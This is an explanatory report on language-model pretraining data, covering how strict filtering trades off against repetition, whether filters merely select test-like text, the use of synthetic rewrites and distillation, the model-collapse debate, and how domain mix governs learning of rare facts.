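A model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat one trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu is also strictly filtered. At 280 billion tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the details of the classifier used to filter the data.

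The paper's best-known comparison is less controlled. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 percent after 15 trillion. Li, Fang and colleagues say their model took 6.6 times less compute, which agrees with the 6 × N × D formula. But the two models had different recipes and tokenizers, and the team had added code and mathematics to the web text, including a large share of mathematics near the end of training. Their model was still weaker on code and mathematics than on language. Later pipelines have improved on DCLM's. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset from *FLUX* (2026) needed 34 percent less compute to reach the same average score as one trained on DCLM's dataset.

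An experiment published in September 2026 compared such gains with those from better model design. The researchers took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a web crawl filtered by a classifier. The researchers trained models using combinations of the recipes and datasets, all with the same tokenizer, and scored them on ten tests. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

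Multiplying these two figures would overstate the combined saving. When the researchers changed data and recipe together, the saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying gives. The comparison also holds compute fixed, not tokens. If a developer split a 12-fold saving equally between parameters and tokens, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, each token of the better dataset would replace about 3.5 tokens of the old one.

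The experiment was tiny. By the same rule, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four million times as much compute. Many improvements in model design help only in large runs, where they keep training stable. The tests were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, which probably explains why the Pile, a varied collection with medical papers, code and court opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The experiment is good evidence that data can matter more than design for small models on such tests. It is unclear whether the same is true for leading models, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress.

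### Why the best filter depends on the budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget must repeat it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Reaching that total would take five passes over DCLM-Baseline, but only one over the text left by a filter that kept a tenth of the original pool. Since a model learns less from repeated text, at some point it must learn more from new mediocre text than from another pass over excellent text.

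Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found such a point for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a standard filter kept the 10 percent whose captions best matched their images. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the unfiltered pool three to four times.

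To predict such crossings, the researchers modeled the error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. They assumed that b halves after a fixed number of showings. Good data starts with a more negative b, but the developer has less of it and repeats it more, so it loses its advantage sooner. Their crossing point doesn't apply to language models, because developers often train CLIP models for 30 or 40 passes over the data, and these models learn from each sample by comparing it with many others.

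Several groups have found an effect in the same direction for language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained on differently filtered text. The best cut-off kept the top 3 percent of the pool at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30 percent at 10²³. None of these runs needed repeated data, so scarcity can't fully explain the looser cut-off. Larger models also seem better able to use varied text.

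The training recipe partly determines how soon repetition cancels the benefit of a strict filter. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten passes over a filtered dataset with one pass over the ten-times-larger dataset it came from. The filtered text gave better results at every budget they tried, provided that they increased weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the usual weight decay raised the ten-pass score from 48.9 to 52.3. One pass over fresh text filtered the same way gave 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score. The researchers expect a looser filter to work better once data is much scarcer than compute.

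The trade-off matters most for languages with less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) studied it for German with a fixed budget of 100 billion training tokens. They trained classifiers to find pages that were coherent, informative and educational, and the pages that met all three criteria held 28 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model trained on these pages 3.6 times over averaged 39.2 percent on six tests, compared with 34.4 percent for a model trained once on 100 billion tokens of randomly sampled text. At 1 billion parameters, the gap was 5.1 points.

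The researchers built a separate tokenizer for each dataset. The filtered core took 1.32 tokens per word and the random text 1.49, so the model trained on the core saw about 13 percent more words. That difference can explain very little of the gap. When they doubled the training tokens to 200 billion, or 7.2 passes over the core, the smaller model's average rose by only 0.9 points, about a fifth of the gain from choosing the text.

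In one case, filtered data did worse than the random text. A model trained on another group's 21-billion-token German dataset, repeated 4.8 times, scored 33.1 percent. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that the dataset's makers used to label pages. An outsider who knew only that a developer had filtered its data strictly could not tell which of these cases applied.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, combined quality and repetition in one formula. They ranked web documents by a quality score and divided them into six groups, numbered from d = 0 for the top 5 percent to d = 5 for the bottom 20 percent. The "information" a model gains from training is a sum over the groups:

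I = Σ f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − exp(−λ × R_d / log K))

M_d is the number of unique tokens from group d, R_d is the average number of times the model sees each of them, and K is the total number of tokens seen. The expression in brackets rises towards 1 as R_d grows, so each repeat adds less. The constant λ is larger for larger models, which get more from the first passes and less from later ones. The researchers assumed that the value of a token, f_d, shrinks by the same factor from each group to the next, and their fit put that factor at about 0.4. On a first pass, a token from the second-best group is worth 40 percent of one from the best, and a token from the fifth group is worth less than 3 percent.

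They fitted the formula to 27 training runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15 percent. Ranking datasets is harder than that figure suggests, because losses differ little between mixtures. For 25 new mixtures, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76. The "loss" is converted from accuracy on five tests, so the fitted values of f_d apply to those tests.

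With 500 billion source tokens available, a 1.2-billion-parameter model should, under the formula, take 76 percent of its training tokens from the top group if it trains on 300 billion tokens, and 50 percent if it trains on a trillion. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the shares are 55 and 40 percent. As in the other studies, larger models and longer runs call for looser selection. The exact shares are less reliable than this trend because the formula, like the 2023 law for effective tokens, has no term for repeats that make a model worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, taking 40 percent from the top group means about 16 passes over the same 25 billion tokens.

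Mohri and colleagues tested whether any filter would still help a developer with unlimited compute. They drew 670 million tokens from the Common Crawl pool, applied five filters of different strictness, and trained models of several sizes for many passes on each version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on unfiltered text as on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five. A large enough model even improved when the researchers added web pages with their words shuffled into random order, presumably because related words still occurred together.

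This result is compatible with the German one because filtering helps less as training on the same pool continues, and the two experiments stopped at different stages. The German pool holds roughly 390 billion tokens, judging by its average document length, so a budget of 200 billion is about half a pass. With a 1-billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text overtook a standard filter after about one pass over a 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. For the whole 240-trillion-token pool, they project that this would happen near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. The projection extends small experiments by many orders of magnitude, but it suggests that filtering could still matter in the next few years.

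### Do filters only select practice material for the tests?

Researchers judge filters by test scores, so a filter could look good merely because it selects text that resembles the tests. The most direct form of this problem is contamination, where the training data contains test questions and answers. Li, Fang and colleagues checked for it by deleting passages of DCLM-Baseline that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and training again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4 percent, so leaked questions don't explain those results.

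Resemblance without copying is harder to rule out. Kim, Chung and colleagues measured it by comparing word frequencies:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all the words in a test, and P(w) is its share of the training data. The sum is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the data. Across four datasets, ten tests and three model sizes, models trained on datasets with a lower sum were consistently more accurate, including on tests where C4 beat datasets with better reputations.

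That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the overlap deliberately. They kept the 20 percent of FineWeb-Edu documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens. These models averaged 61.9 percent on the seven tests, compared with 59.1 percent for models trained on random documents. On four untargeted tests, the scores were 43.4 and 42.6 percent, a difference within the variation between training runs. Contamination explained little of the gain. In the same experiment with DCLM-Baseline, removing documents that contained test passages reduced the gain from 4.1 to 3.4 points. The objection is therefore partly right, since selecting text to match a test's words raises the score on that test and does little for others.

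Other evidence suggests that filtering can bring broader gains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected documents that resembled 39 varied tests, trained models on them, and evaluated the models on ten other tests. These models matched or beat models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Targeting the ten tests directly gave higher scores on them but made the models less capable elsewhere. The wider range of target tests probably explains much of the difference from the results of Kim, Chung and colleagues, whose seven tests all concerned common sense or school science.

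Aynetdinov and colleagues also tested the German models on assistant-style requests after identical post-training, with three language models grading 1,000 answers. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text answered correctly 24 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the one trained on random text. Mohri and colleagues found that, at low compute, filtered data also gave a lower loss on three collections of ordinary and educational text, so the benefit isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But it depends on what the filter favours, and the word-overlap measure failed to rank datasets for grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. None of these experiments measured dangerous skills.

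Kim, Chung and colleagues also tried their filter on a 30-billion-parameter model partway through its training. In the usual second stage, the model trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, and its MMLU score rose from 71.2 to 75.6 percent. With filtered web text, a second stage of only 200 billion tokens raised the score to 74.3 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the model scored 48.6 percent after the longer stage and 48.8 percent after the shorter one. The developer could therefore cut the second stage's token count by nine tenths with little loss in the abilities these two tests measure. The gains may not extend to every skill, because the filter needs a target to match.

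## Synthetic data: text written by other models

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it, loosen the filter, or have a language model write more. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. Each synthetic token counts the same as one written by a person, but what the new model learns from synthetic data depends on which model produced it and how.

### Rephrasing, generation from scratch and distillation

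In rephrasing, the developer gives a model (the generator) a real document and asks it to rewrite the document, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example that starts with a sentence about the Delphi method, a forecasting technique that the US military developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The generator turned the sentence into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer.

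In generation from scratch, the generator receives only a topic or a few keywords and writes something new, such as a textbook chapter. The facts come from what the generator learned in its training.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up the stronger model's abilities. It overlaps with the other two methods. A textbook chapter written by a stronger model is clearly distillation, and a rephrased web page can be partly distillation if the generator corrects errors or adds explanations. Generators often depart from the source text. When Yu and Xiong asked an ordinary 1-billion-parameter chat model to turn documents into questions and answers, only 34.8 percent of the results were faithful to the source, and 57.0 percent contained wrong or unsupported answers.

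### Why a rewrite can teach more than a repeat

A model learns less each time a text is repeated, partly because it can lower its loss by memorising the exact wording. A rewrite expresses the same content in different words, so knowing the facts helps the model predict it more than having memorised the original does. A question-and-answer version also gives the model practice at producing a fact when asked, which the original page may not.

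The data processing inequality implies that a generator that learned only from a corpus can't add new knowledge about the world by rewriting it. Its rewrites can still make the existing information easier to learn, which matters because a model of limited size doesn't extract everything a corpus contains, however many times it trains on it. Most experiments on whether this happens in practice use a generator trained on far more data than the corpus, which makes it hard to separate easier learning from distillation.

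### Mixing rephrased text with web text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared the methods in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They started from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased some of them, either in clear encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers then measured held-out loss on a varied set of English texts. The table gives their results for different mixtures.

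| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger budgets |
| Rephrased only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |

Rephrased text helps a lot in a mixture but not at all by itself, probably in part because of vocabulary. The researchers found that words common in the test texts but rare in a training set caused high loss, and that every dataset had such gaps. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web did, so training on both left fewer gaps. But Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test texts, and it still didn't give the best results, so vocabulary coverage can't be the full explanation.

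In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30 percent. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5 percent in small runs and grew with scale. A stronger generator didn't reliably write better training text. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better than those by a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were consistently worse. This suggests that rephrasing doesn't work mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, since the largest generator should then have had an advantage.

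The speed-up would likely be smaller for most developers, because they don't train on unfiltered web pages. Some of the gain from rephrasing comes from cleaning the text, which a good filter also does. Kang and colleagues also extended their curves to 8 trillion tokens, forty times the length of their longest runs, and the curves suggested that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

### How much to rewrite as budgets grow

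Kang and colleagues treated the synthetic text as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included the cost of writing it:

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

The first term is the usual training compute. N_r is the number of parameters in the generator, and R is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The generator needs about two operations per parameter to read each token of the source and two more to write each token of the new version. The researchers combined this with a law for the loss:

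L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The N and D terms come from the Chinchilla formula. E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and tokens, now depends on the share of rewrites, because rewriting changes how closely the training text resembles the test text. F is an overfitting penalty that applies only when the model trains on the T available real tokens more than once.

They fitted the law to small runs on FineWeb-Edu, with rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For general text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²² FLOP. They tested the forecast by training four models with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget, using 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites. The model with 32 percent had the lowest loss, averaging 0.983 bits per byte over 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained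 on real text alone. It also had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16, so a model trained partly on rewrites can outperform the model that wrote them.

The results for each kind of text suggest that much of this gain was distillation. On code in many programming languages, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the improvement in the average. The loss barely changed on C4, an ordinary web dataset (from 0.827 to 0.828), or on Wikipedia text (from 0.726 to 0.716). SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu lacks. On tests of those two subjects, the best share of rewrites was as high as 100 percent, and training on rewrites alone cut the loss on code tests from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. A model can therefore gain much of its skill in a subject from the model that wrote its training text, and an auditor who inspected only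 the original web pages would miss the source of that skill.

This experiment is also the main evidence against a more pessimistic forecast by Qin and colleagues, who applied their law for repeated text to paraphrases, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters and the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that an unlimited supply of paraphrases is worth at most about seven times the original corpus for a model with 100 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million, and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. They concluded that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

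The 22-billion-parameter run contradicts that conclusion, but less directly than the averages suggest. Qin and colleagues tested how much more a model can gain from a fixed corpus by training on paraphrases of it, as measured by loss on text of the same kind. In the 22-billion-parameter run, real text was plentiful, and most of the improvement was on text unlike the training corpus. The rewrites made little difference on ordinary web text, which is the closest comparison to Qin and colleagues' test.

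### Learning from rewrites by an equal

Using a generator that has learned no more than the model in training gives a cleaner test of whether rewriting helps without distillation. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues ran this test on 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using only pages archived before 2023 so that few were machine-written. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they first trained a generator of that size for one pass over the corpus. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't follow instructions well, so they also trained it on 1,000 documents that a much stronger model had rewritten, a total of 7 million tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the size of the corpus. The generator then rewrote the whole corpus, and the researchers trained a new model on a mixture of real and rewritten text.

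At every model size, the best mixture of real text and rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on real text alone. The runs on real text overfitted after about three passes, while those with rewrites could make use of more compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at a budget equal to three passes to 71 percent at 24 passes. On question-answering tests, however, real text alone was slightly better up to the equivalent of six passes.

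The generator wasn't wholly independent of a stronger model because of the 1,000 examples, but these are far too few to carry much general knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn more from a corpus after an equally capable model has rewritten it. Nobody has published a comparable test for models much larger than 3 billion parameters.

### Stretching a small corpus further

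The arrangement of rewrites also matters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from the same researchers as the earlier work on unlimited compute, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of real web text. The best model trained by repeating that text had a held-out loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rephrasings of each document by Llama 3.1 8B, and tuning the mixture of real and synthetic text, lowered the loss to 3.41. The standard recipe would have needed 1.48 times as much real data to reach that loss.

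They next joined all versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, instead of shuffling the rephrased versions among other documents. That raised the figure to 1.64. The original usually has more detail than its rephrasings, so the model has to predict a more detailed text from less detailed ones, and the researchers suspect that this harder task teaches more. In another kind of megadoc, the generator inserted explanations at 32 points in the original, each linking what came before to what came after, which raised the figure to 1.80. Much of the benefit seems to come from longer training, because the best settings for megadocs allowed five times as many training steps before overfitting.

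These gains are useful, but they took billions of synthetic tokens. Judging by their average length, the 32 rephrasings of each document come to about 3.7 billion tokens in all, and they improved the model about as much as 96 million more tokens of real text would have. The inserted explanations helped more, matching 160 million tokens of real text, even though they come to only about 2.2 billion tokens.

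Yu and Xiong got much more out of each synthetic token with SynPro. They trained two small generators by reinforcement learning, one to rephrase documents and one to recast them as tasks such as questions or comparisons. The generators earned a higher reward for text that was well written, faithful to the source, and not yet learned well by the model in training. When that model stopped improving, the researchers updated the generators and had them write a new batch. Each model had only a tenth of the real text that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests. The last column is for a model trained on as many tokens as SynPro used, all of them fresh.

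| Model | Real tokens available | Tokens seen with SynPro | Repetition only | SynPro | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 48.0 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 56.8 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 69.9 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

By this measure, SynPro got 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens from the small corpora as repetition did. Without the faithfulness reward, the smallest model's effective tokens fell from 34.1 to 13.8 billion.

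The comparison with fresh text probably makes SynPro look better than it is. Yu and Xiong calculated effective tokens from test accuracy instead of loss, and much of the synthetic text was in question form, like most of the tests. The 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro model scored 45.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared with 40.6 percent for the model trained on fresh text. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the SynPro model scored 49.2 percent and the other model scored 52.6. The generators also had more than the small corpus to draw on, because they started from a chat model already trained on a great deal of other text.

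### The data and compute behind the generator

By the compute formula, the 22-billion-parameter model's budget of 10²² FLOP is enough for about 75 billion training tokens. About 24 billion of these are rewrites, which took less than 2 percent of the budget to generate. But SmolLM2, which wrote them, had itself trained on 11 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model's token count therefore leaves out a generator trained on about 150 times as many tokens, with eleven times the new model's compute budget. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their formula omits the compute used to train the generator.

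The gap is even wider in the megadoc experiment, where the corpus had 200 million tokens and the generator had trained on about 15 trillion. In SynPro, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that checked the rewrites, had trained on 36 trillion tokens.

It would be wrong to add the generator's tokens to those of every model that uses its text. One generator can serve many developers, and a rewrite passes on only a small part of what the generator knows. But an official who sees a count of 75 billion tokens would reasonably expect a model that had learned from 75 billion tokens of human writing, and would have no means of correcting that estimate unless the developer disclosed the generator. (A generator can also pass on behavioural traits through text that looks harmless.)

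### The argument that models will collapse

Some researchers expect synthetic text to make models worse, and eventually useless. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave this argument its best-known form. They define model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Their argument has four premises:

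1. Models will write a growing share of the web, and developers will train new models on it indiscriminately.
2. Every model copies its training text imperfectly. A finite sample misses rare things, a model of limited size can't represent everything, and the training method adds errors of its own.
3. The next model learns from this flawed copy, so it inherits the errors and adds more.
4. Each generation trains only on text from the one before, so nothing restores what has been lost.

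Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one sentence in a million mentions some obscure fact, and a developer samples a million sentences from a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37 percent. If none does, the fact is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't pass it on. The researchers prove that after enough generations, a simple model of this kind repeats a single output forever.

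They also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the passages, fine-tuned another copy on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

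That last result suggests that the fourth premise matters most. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that premise directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters, had each write a new dataset as large as the original, and trained the next model from scratch. Held-out loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

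The models in the second group had more data, so the researchers also tested a replacement dataset that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories. Loss still rose, though more slowly. Two datasets with the same number of tokens therefore had opposite effects, depending on whether they still included the original text.

They explain this mathematically in a simple case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from its predecessor. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i². The total then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

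### Does keeping real text solve the problem?

Mixing in real text does not satisfy every critic. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a similar mathematical model in which a fixed share p of the training data is synthetic. As the dataset grows, most of the error disappears, but an extra amount remains:

extra error ≈ p² × M

M measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real relationship. Unless p shrinks to zero, more data eventually stops helping, and the researchers call this collapse even when p is only 1 percent. But at 1 percent, p² is one ten-thousandth, so the floor may be too low to matter. When p is one third, p² is one ninth, which could be serious if the synthetic text is poor.

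The two groups mean different things by collapse, so they don't really contradict each other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stops falling. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer, a co-author of both replies, argues that the catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions, since developers keep their old data and work to improve it.

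Evidence from ordinary pretraining mostly supports that view. Kang and colleagues saw no harm from rephrased text at the scales they tested, and they project from their fits that nearly every mixture with synthetic text would end at a lower loss than unfiltered web text alone. But they saw something like the predicted damage with textbooks written from scratch. In SynPro, discarding earlier synthetic batches and training only on the newest one cut the effective tokens from 34.1 to 18.3 billion, which also supports adding new batches over replacing old ones. However, Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic text, and SynPro tested only a few rounds. Nobody has followed large models through many generations as the web fills with their output.

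Researchers also have not settled how much real text is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a larger requirement than earlier theory implied and cites evidence that adding a small fixed share of real text may not be enough. A developer who collects new web pages may not know how much of the text people wrote.

The most credible danger is the gradual loss of rare material. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data in an experiment with pictures of faces, broad features survived but details such as glasses were lost. Yu and Xiong found that ordinary rephrasing made text more predictable and removed the most unusual text, and that their faithfulness reward reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) predicts that losing rare material flattens the curve of loss against tokens and can even make a model lose skills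 it had. Average held-out loss is a poor warning of this because rare text makes up so little of the average.

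## Domain mix: the share of tokens given to each subject

A model can also fail to learn rare material that is present in its training data. A pretraining corpus combines sources such as web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The domain mix is the share of training tokens that each subject, language or type of source receives, and these shares are very uneven. For example, more than 95 percent of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, a family of open models, came from the web and less than 0.1 percent from Wikipedia (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*).

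### How many times a model meets a fact

Measuring how much a model has learned from real text is hard because nobody can list every fact in a corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on short biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and inserted these details into sentence templates. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate that they contained about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the researchers used their prediction errors to work out how many bits each model had stored.

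Allen-Zhu and Li counted exposures, the number of times a fact appears in training in any wording. Exposures differ from epochs because a single pass over the web might include the capital of the United States a million times and the birthplace of a minor official once. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1. (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.) At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. A lack of space therefore can't be the only reason that models of this size fail to learn many obscure facts.

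Suppose a fact appears once in each of 50 documents in a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, and the developer trains for one pass. The table shows two ways to change the training data.

| Training data | Tokens seen | Exposures to the fact | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 1 trillion | 50 | Original share |
| Unrelated text added | 2 trillion | 50 | Half |
| Fact's domain sampled four times as often | 1 trillion | 200 | Four times |

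Suppose a fact appears once in each of 50 documents, and training uses each document once. Doubling the token count with unrelated text gives the model no new chance to learn the fact. Sampling the domain four times as often raises the number of exposures from 50 to 200 and keeps the total token count the same by reducing the share given to other subjects. The 200 exposures still come from the same 50 documents.

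### When unrelated text gets in the way

The added text may even make the model less likely to learn the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by drawing one eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and seven eighths from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the models had almost no chance to learn about any of them. The models still saw every useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as many tokens as it would have without the junk. Even so, they stored as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge they stored without the junk.

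More exposures repaired most of the damage. But even after 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, which took 80 times as many tokens as the junk-free run with 100 exposures, the models still stored 1.3 times less useful knowledge than the models in that run.

The effect depends a lot on what the other text contains. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the models learned those few biographies early and had little left to learn from them. Marking the start of each useful biography with a special token also helped, cutting the twentyfold loss to twofold. In practice, a developer could get a similar effect by putting the website's name before each document. Real web text falls between the random junk and the repetitive junk, so the twentyfold figure is a poor estimate for commercial models. But the experiment shows that a model can train on eight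 times as many tokens and learn much less about a given subject.

### Thresholds for rare subjects

Gu and colleagues found that a model may learn almost nothing about a subject until the subject's share of the training tokens passes a threshold. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of ordinary web text mixed with similar biographies, which covered 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 25 percent of the tokens or less, the models could complete almost none of the facts. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 percent.

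When biographies made up 20 percent of the tokens, accuracy stayed near zero even after the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens and the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The model had enough capacity for the facts. At about 48 bits per person, the biographies held roughly 15 million bits, while 70 million parameters could store about 140 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate.

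Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a competition for capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a model gains most by using its capacity for whatever reduces that average most. Storing a fact helps only when the fact comes up. If it comes up rarely, the model lowers its loss more by improving its predictions of ordinary web text. A larger model has already learned more of the common patterns and gains less from refining them further, so rarer facts become worth storing. Under the Chinchilla formula, this reasoning gives

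f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here f is the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, M is the model's size, and α is the exponent that describes how loss falls with size. The researchers estimated α at 0.283 for their web text, which implies that f should be proportional to M^(−1.283). They then measured f using biographies of varying frequency and found an exponent of −1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

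Consistent with the theory, a model with 410 million parameters learned four times as many facts when the researchers removed half of the biographies from its training data and showed the rest twice as often. These were real Wikipedia biographies, and they made up 10 percent of the tokens in both cases. In another test, the researchers kept that share but added bare records of each person's name, birth date and occupation. The records packed more exposures into the same number of tokens, and with enough of them the model learned 20 times as many facts.

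Similar thresholds appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in the simple task of calculating a line's slope. In a real corpus the change would probably be less sudden, because facts differ in how common they are and how hard they are to learn. A model's knowledge of a subject could then improve gradually even though each fact still has its own threshold.

### Tests on larger models

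Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested the same idea on models that people actually use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service then checked the references against publication databases. (One of the researchers co-founded the service, but their colleagues ran a separate check in which it agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings.)

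Among 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in recall. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and 405B on almost the same number of tokens, but the service fully verified 30 percent of the smaller model's references and 72 percent of the larger one's. The papers that the larger model recalled correctly had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller model, so the larger model had learned about less famous work.

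Model size doesn't fully make up for a topic's rarity. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. The number of published works is only a rough guide to how often a topic appears in the training data, and the researchers could neither see nor change that data.

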